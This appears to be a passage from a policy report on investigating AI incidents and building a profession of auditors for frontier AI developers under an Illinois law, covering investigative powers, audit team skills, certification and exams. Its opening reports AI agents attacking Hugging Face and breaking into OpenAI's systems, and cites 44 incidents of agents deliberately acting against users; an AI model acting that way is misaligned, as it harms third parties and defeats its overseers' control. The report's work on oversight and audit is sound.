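The first of these may be the most serious omission. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could test whether the model would attack again in a similar situation. Transcripts can show what an agent wrote before it acted, but to find out whether the impossible exercises, the message board or something in training led to the attack, investigators would have to change one of them at a time.

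METR accepts that a narrower first investigation is useful because it gives the public basic facts sooner. The investigators did this well in their six days at OpenAI. The danger is that a company will see no need for another investigation. METR had already documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so investigators would also need to find out whether different incidents had the same cause.

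### Investigators with legal powers

After a plane crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, not the airline, decides what to investigate. It can subpoena documents and witnesses and examine the wreckage without the company's consent. Airlines and manufacturers contribute technical staff, but the Board determines the probable cause and publishes its report. Federal law bars the use of that report as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The Board can't fine anyone or force a regulator to accept its recommendations.

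Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, say that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's conduct. As far as they know, everyone who has examined the incident did so with OpenAI's permission. They propose a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. State attorneys general had also expressed interest, but prosecutors look mainly for violations of the law, and a company that expects a lawsuit will be careful about what its engineers say.

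An investigator with the Safety Board's powers could have covered the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, asked for the research model under secure conditions and published without the company's approval. It would not have had to worry about being invited back. It could also have ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence from the moment the attack came to light. That order would not have saved the agents' earlier messages, which OpenAI had erased on 6 July, before the attack, when it replaced the system they were using to communicate. OpenAI did this to fix a security problem and had no reason to think the messages would be evidence of a later crime.

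A government agency might be slower than METR, whose team started work 13 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The agency would struggle to hire people with the same skills, but it could contract with METR, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, and use its legal powers to get the access that METR had to negotiate.

Legal powers would not help investigators read the large volume of evidence. If a court had ordered OpenAI to hand over another month of transcripts, the investigators would have needed the same unreliable AI agents to read them. Greenblatt thinks incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than AI is improving at helping people understand them. The agents under investigation wrote their reasoning in ordinary language, but future ones may not. Companies could make the work easier by storing agents' records, with exact times, in a system the agents can't access. The transcripts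 from July had no times for individual actions, so the team spent part of its six days reconstructing those times.

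## The skills and training an AI auditor needs

Specialists in how AI models behave investigated the Hugging Face attack. An Illinois auditor will need some of their knowledge, but will also have to inspect security records, question managers and decide whether a company has kept its promises. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in a Chicago Tribune column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, that the state has demanded an audit from "a profession that does not exist". The Malackowskis co-founded an AI assurance company and would gain from a recognised profession, but they are right about the law, which does not require auditors to hold a licence. No professional board can discipline a bad auditor.

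The trade group NetChoice (2026) went further in its May testimony against the bill, arguing that developers couldn't comply because there were no auditors to hire and no standards for auditors to follow. It objected in part to a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk. NetChoice asked whether a 0.1% or 0.01% chance was reasonable, which no auditor could have answered. The Act that Pritzker signed doesn't contain that ban, so auditors won't have to answer that question.

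The Malackowskis are more hopeful because they see a precedent in electrical safety. In 1894, when electricity was causing building fires, an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical products. It became Underwriters Laboratories. In their account, somebody always finds a way to measure a new technology before a profession forms around the measurement. Illinois mostly asks auditors to check whether a company kept its promises. By the Malackowskis' reasoning, it would have been too early to ask auditors to measure how safe a model is.

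### Who could do the work

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that supported the law, says in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* that AI companies are widely expected to consider the Big Four accounting firms for audits. These firms know how to compare a company's conduct with its written rules. The Malackowskis think the firms will easily hire technical experts but struggle to fit the experts' work into an audit method. EU audits of online platforms support this view, since the same firms were good at checking complaint procedures but often avoided judging algorithms.

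Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know how to test models but have little experience checking a whole company's compliance or signing a formal opinion. They are also small. METR's team inside Anthropic has six people, and three investigators went to OpenAI.

The Malackowskis add that many evaluators have research relationships with developers, which they say the law forbids. This overstates the rule, which bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A shared research project isn't necessarily a financial interest, although free use of a developer's models might be.

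Security testers are probably the easiest to find, because banks and software companies have hired them for decades. Many firms also specialise in AI assurance. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, cite an estimate that more than 500 companies in the UK sell AI assurance goods or services, about 80 of them specialists. Some of the 500 sell tools rather than audits. Checking a hiring tool for bias also does little to prepare an auditor to examine how a developer tests whether its model could help someone make biological weapons.

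Illinois needs fairly few auditors. Suppose eight developers need an audit, and each audit takes ten people ten weeks. That is 800 weeks of work, or about 17 people working full time for a year. If each team includes one expert on biological weapons, two such experts could cover all eight teams, provided the developers spread their audits over the year. If every developer wants its audit in the same ten weeks, Illinois will need eight of these experts.

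There are probably enough specialists for the Illinois audits, though few of them have worked together on anything similar. They would be much scarcer if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act or California placed evaluators inside every large developer, because both measures would need the same people.

### A team for one Illinois audit

An auditor's duties under the Act call for quite different skills.

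| What the Act covers | What the auditor would do | Main skills |
|---|---|---|
| How the company decides that a model is dangerous | Check that the company ran the tests it promised and acted on the scores | Model testing, with help from a biologist or a hacking expert |
| Protection of model weights | Compare the access rules with the logs and try out a sample of the controls | Information security |
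| The report on each new model | Compare the published report with the test records | Model testing and sampling of records |
| False statements about catastrophic risk | Compare the company's public claims with its internal evidence | Law and model testing |
| Internal controls and the authority of senior staff | Interview employees and look for decisions that the safety manager changed | Interviewing and control testing (checking sample cases to see whether a procedure works) |
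| The auditor's report | Decide whether there is enough evidence and which failures are material | Audit method and professional ethics |

Some of these checks are simple. Morrison Foerster notes that a developer's report on a new model must describe how involved third-party evaluators were in assessing catastrophic risks. An auditor could check that description by calling the evaluators.

Other checks need several specialists at once. Suppose a company promises to test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons, and to add safeguards if it scores above 60. The records show a score of 58 and no extra safeguards, so an auditor who only compared the score with the threshold would pass the company. But the team's model tester notices that the company ran the test three weeks before it finished training the model. An engineer tells the interviewer that the last three weeks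 of training included a large collection of laboratory manuals, and the biologist thinks these could have raised the score by more than two points. The lawyer then works out whether testing an unfinished version counts as testing "each new model", and the lead auditor decides whether the lapse is material.

A compliance audit team needs someone who knows biology, even though it doesn't strictly have to judge whether a company's tests were any good. Many companies promise "appropriate" safeguards in their frameworks, and an auditor who knows no biology can't tell what is appropriate, or recognise a false claim that a model gives no useful help to someone making a biological weapon.

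Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, has a stricter rule for choosing a team. He told Krywko that every job at the developer needs a counterpart among the auditors, because otherwise nobody can check how well the company does that job. For an AI developer, the audit team would need people who understand how to collect training data, run the training, build the computing systems, write safety tests, secure the network and decide when to release a model.

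The monitoring flaw that METR found at Anthropic offers some support for this, because only people who understood such systems were likely to spot it. But the rule is too strict for simpler checks. An auditor doesn't need to know how to write a test to establish that a company skipped it in August. The auditor needs a counterpart to the developer's specialist mainly to judge how well the specialist did the work.

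No individual could meet Chiodo's rule, so it makes little sense to certify one person for the whole audit. Illinois lets auditors bring in specialists, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or use subcontractors to fill gaps. For example, an accounting firm might lead the audit and hire METR to review the model tests. The lead auditor would still need to know enough about model testing to notice when a subcontractor's conclusion is weaker than it sounds.

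### What practitioners say auditors should know

*Going pro?* draws on interviews with 15 people who work in AI assurance, model evaluation, standards or training. They broadly agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, familiarity with law and policy, and experience managing risk. They thought it unlikely that one person would have deep expertise in all three, and preferred a team of specialists to a group of generalists.

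Such a team also needs people who can explain their field to specialists in another. One interviewee wanted people who could "turn legal requirements into technical specifications". In the biological-weapons example, the lawyer can't interpret "each new model" without learning from the tester how much a model may change in its last weeks of training. Groves and colleagues warn that hiring a mixed team doesn't guarantee such cooperation, and that smaller firms may struggle to pay for all the specialists.

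Interviewees agreed less than they appeared to. They differed over what counted as an audit and which methods an auditor should use. Several thought their own organisation was the best one to write the standards or certify the auditors, which is a good reason not to let any one of them decide who does.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a process developed at Carnegie Mellon University that depends heavily on interviews. An auditor talks to everyone from senior managers to the people an AI system affects, and collects data and documents. The auditor then grades how the team worked and what it produced at each stage, from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

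The researchers tried the interviews on two systems. They spoke to four people at a large private firm about its tool for labelling documents, and to seven people involved with a system that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. At the private firm, they learned things that an auditor who only measured the tool's accuracy would have missed. Managers had pushed for the tool to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. The team hadn't properly consulted the tool's intended users, and a designer said the team was "building something that no one was asking for". The firm never deployed the tool.

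The trials also showed why interviewing takes skill. One housing worker said the questions were so far outside their usual way of thinking that they didn't know whether their answers had helped. At least three successive teams had worked on the housing system, so the auditor also had to find out who had been there for a given decision. Kim and colleagues conclude that auditors need training in how to rephrase questions for non-technical staff without changing what they are trying to find out. The same skill would be useful at a frontier developer, where an auditor might have to ask a training engineer and a board member about the same delayed release.

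These early tests had serious limits. The researchers didn't collect the systems' data or performance results, so they tested only part of their process. They also didn't check whether independent teams grading the same system would agree. Three of the six outside experts they consulted thought that differences in auditors' skills or judgement could cause errors, and one warned that such errors could be "quite severe". Another doubted whether the process was specific enough. One expert also said the process was less suited to general-purpose AI, which is the kind Illinois auditors will examine.

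Two of the experts wanted auditors to have a continuing partnership with the company and help it improve. This may work for voluntary advice, but an auditor who helps a developer write its framework and later audits that framework is checking their own work. An interviewee in *Going pro?* considered it part of the job to know the difference between preparing a client for an audit and auditing it. Some of New York's auditors had mixed the two roles, so training should cover the difference.

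### Existing courses and certificates

Certification is usually recognition that a person is competent, and accreditation is the same recognition for an organisation. Several bodies already offer one or the other for AI, but none of the main schemes is designed for auditing a frontier developer.

| Scheme | Who can enter | What it covers | How it tests competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced in AI Audit, from the IT auditors' association ISACA | People who already hold a recognised audit qualification | AI governance and risk, AI operations, and audit tools and techniques | Multiple-choice exam |
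| AI governance certificate from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) | Anyone | AI law, governance and risk, mainly for staff who manage their own company's AI | Multiple-choice exam |
| ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard | Firms that certify other companies' management of AI | The firm's competence, impartiality and procedures | Review by an accreditation body, which can watch the firm at work |

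ISACA's certificate is the closest match for the person leading an Illinois audit, because candidates must already know how to audit. To pass, they have to answer questions about AI, but they don't have to question a reluctant engineer or work out why a model scored badly on a test. IAPP's certificate is a reasonable introduction to the rules, but it wasn't designed for outside auditors.

Two other organisations, BABL AI and ForHumanity, train AI auditors and certify them under their own programmes. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors offers courses and codes of conduct. One person Groves and colleagues interviewed said it is hard to tell which certificates imply real ability and which "just look nice".

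ISO/IEC 42006 has more practical checks, but the firms it covers certify companies against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. That standard mainly concerns whether a company has suitable procedures for managing AI, and an auditor interviewed for *Going pro?* complained that a company could meet some of its criteria "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". An accredited firm could therefore do its job correctly and still certify a developer with poor safety tests.

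Governments have been slower to act. In September 2025, the UK announced that it would bring together professional bodies, assurance firms and others to write a code of ethics and a skills framework for AI assurance, which could later lead to certification or registration of individuals. Starting with ethics is sensible, since a rule against auditing your own work will still apply when today's testing methods are obsolete. But a code won't do much about dishonest auditors unless someone enforces it.

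Virginia considered a bill under which the state's IT agency would have licensed independent verification organisations, with advice from a new AI safety board (Virginia Public Access Project, 2026). Legislators approved a study instead, by 84 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, according to Fathom (2026), which supports such organisations. The text published by the Virginia Legislative Information System required a state commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether to create a framework. If the commission favoured one, it also had to examine whether licensing was feasible and which agency could run it.

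NetChoice had asked Illinois to do something similar, and to start the audits only after a study confirmed that qualified auditors existed. A study would have been useful, but waiting for a profession to develop on its own could take a long time. One certification specialist told Groves and colleagues that the most straightforward way to build the profession would be to require yearly audits starting a couple of years ahead. Illinois has roughly done this, but it has not decided who is qualified.

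### Certifying people or accrediting firms

One advantage of certifying auditors individually is that a professional body could revoke the certificate of a lead auditor who approves a company after reading only its policies. That person could then no longer lead audits at any firm, whereas a firm that lost its accreditation could close and reopen under another name with the same staff.

But certifying individuals could exclude some of the best people. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that many experienced practitioners don't need another certificate. If they don't get one, the certificate may even become a sign of inexperience. An Illinois audit that needs a biologist might then get a generalist instead, because only the generalist is certified.

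Accrediting firms suits the work better than accrediting individuals, since an audit needs a team. But a firm may win accreditation with its best specialists and then send junior staff to do the audit. The specialists may also leave, and a firm with only one expert in biological weapons can no longer audit that subject once that person is gone.

The two approaches can be combined. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors with tiers and endorsements for specialties. Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks, so one person could qualify in technical testing and another in law or risk management. A regulator could then accredit a firm only for subjects in which it has a qualified person, and require it to name that person in each audit. The lead auditor would need a separate qualification in weighing evidence and staying independent.

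None of this shows that a team can find a model's flaws. The most direct test is to give the team a problem with a known answer, as Anthropic did when it planted flaws in models. Security testers already take exams like this. In one well-known exam, candidates have about a day to break into a practice network.

A fair test of an audit team would need many models. Suppose a good team finds 75% of planted flaws and a weak team finds 40%. If an examiner gives each team five flawed models and requires it to find four of the flaws, the good team has a 63% chance of passing and the weak team has a 9% chance. With 20 flawed models and a pass mark of 12, the good team's chance rises to 96% and the weak team's falls to 6%. The examiner should also include sound models, so that teams can't pass by calling every model flawed. With 20 sound models added and two days for each model, the exam would take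 80 working days.

That is too long for a licensing exam, although AI agents could do some of the work. It would also test only one part of an Illinois audit. An examiner could test the rest more cheaply by inventing a company. Candidates would review its safety framework, test records and access logs, then interview actors playing its staff, much as medical students practise on actors playing patients. The examiner might hide a skipped test in the records, add thirty unauthorised names to the access log, and tell the actor playing the safety manager to admit only under careful questioning that the chief executive had overruled the manager. A team could finish this in a few days, and the examiner could change the flaws each time.

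Someone also has to set the exam and investigate complaints. Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought regulators should act against auditors who break professional rules. An industry association could write the questions, but it shouldn't make the final decision on whether its own members are competent.

### Pay and hiring from AI companies

Audit firms have to compete with AI companies for the same specialists. If a specialist costs a firm $300,000 a year, including overheads, an audit by ten people over ten weeks would cost about $650,000. If competition raised the cost of each specialist to $900,000, the audit would cost nearly $2 million. A developer with revenue above $500 million could afford either audit, but it could also choose a firm with cheaper, less expert staff. Higher fees won't ensure expertise unless developers have to hire competent teams.

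Charitable funding can help pay specialists. METR has raised enough to do this without charging the companies it reviews. But relying on donations would be risky for an audit that the law requires every year, because a donor can lose interest.

The people who best understand frontier developers have often worked for one. A former employee might know that the official record of a safety decision usually leaves out the real argument, which took place in a private chat. But that person may also own shares in the company, have friends there or hope to go back. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would therefore apply to people moving in either direction between developers and auditors.

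If people who leave a developer can't audit anything for a year, much of their technical knowledge may be out of date when they start. A narrower rule, such as California's, bars them from working on their former employer's audit for 12 months but lets them work on others. They should also have to sell any shares in their former employer before they audit its competitors, since a harsh report on a rival could raise the value of those shares.

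A waiting period causes less waste when it applies to people leaving an audit firm. The developer can hire someone else, and an auditor who can't take a job there for a year has less reason to be lenient. But some specialists may refuse to become auditors if it limits where they can work next, so audit firms might have to pay them more.

### How quickly the skills go out of date

A frontier model evaluator told Groves and colleagues that the methods for testing AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. An auditor who qualified by testing chatbots might therefore need to relearn most of the job before examining a system of hundreds of agents. Some methods can't be taught in advance. While their investigation was under way, investigators at OpenAI had to develop ways to search more than a thousand long transcripts.

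Registered toxicologists in the UK renew their qualifications every five years, which would be far too long for a model tester. A yearly practical exam would be more suitable, perhaps with flaws taken from recent incidents. A biologist's knowledge of how to grow a virus will last longer, but the biologist will need to keep up with what models can explain to an amateur. Interviewing, sampling records and recognising a conflict of interest change much more slowly, so lead auditors could renew those parts of their qualification every few years.

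A single certificate would expire too soon for the lawyer or last too long for the tester, which is another reason to certify skills separately. Legal knowledge can also suddenly become useless. If Illinois decided to accept a federal audit instead of its own, an auditor trained only in the state's rules would have to learn the federal ones before the next audit.
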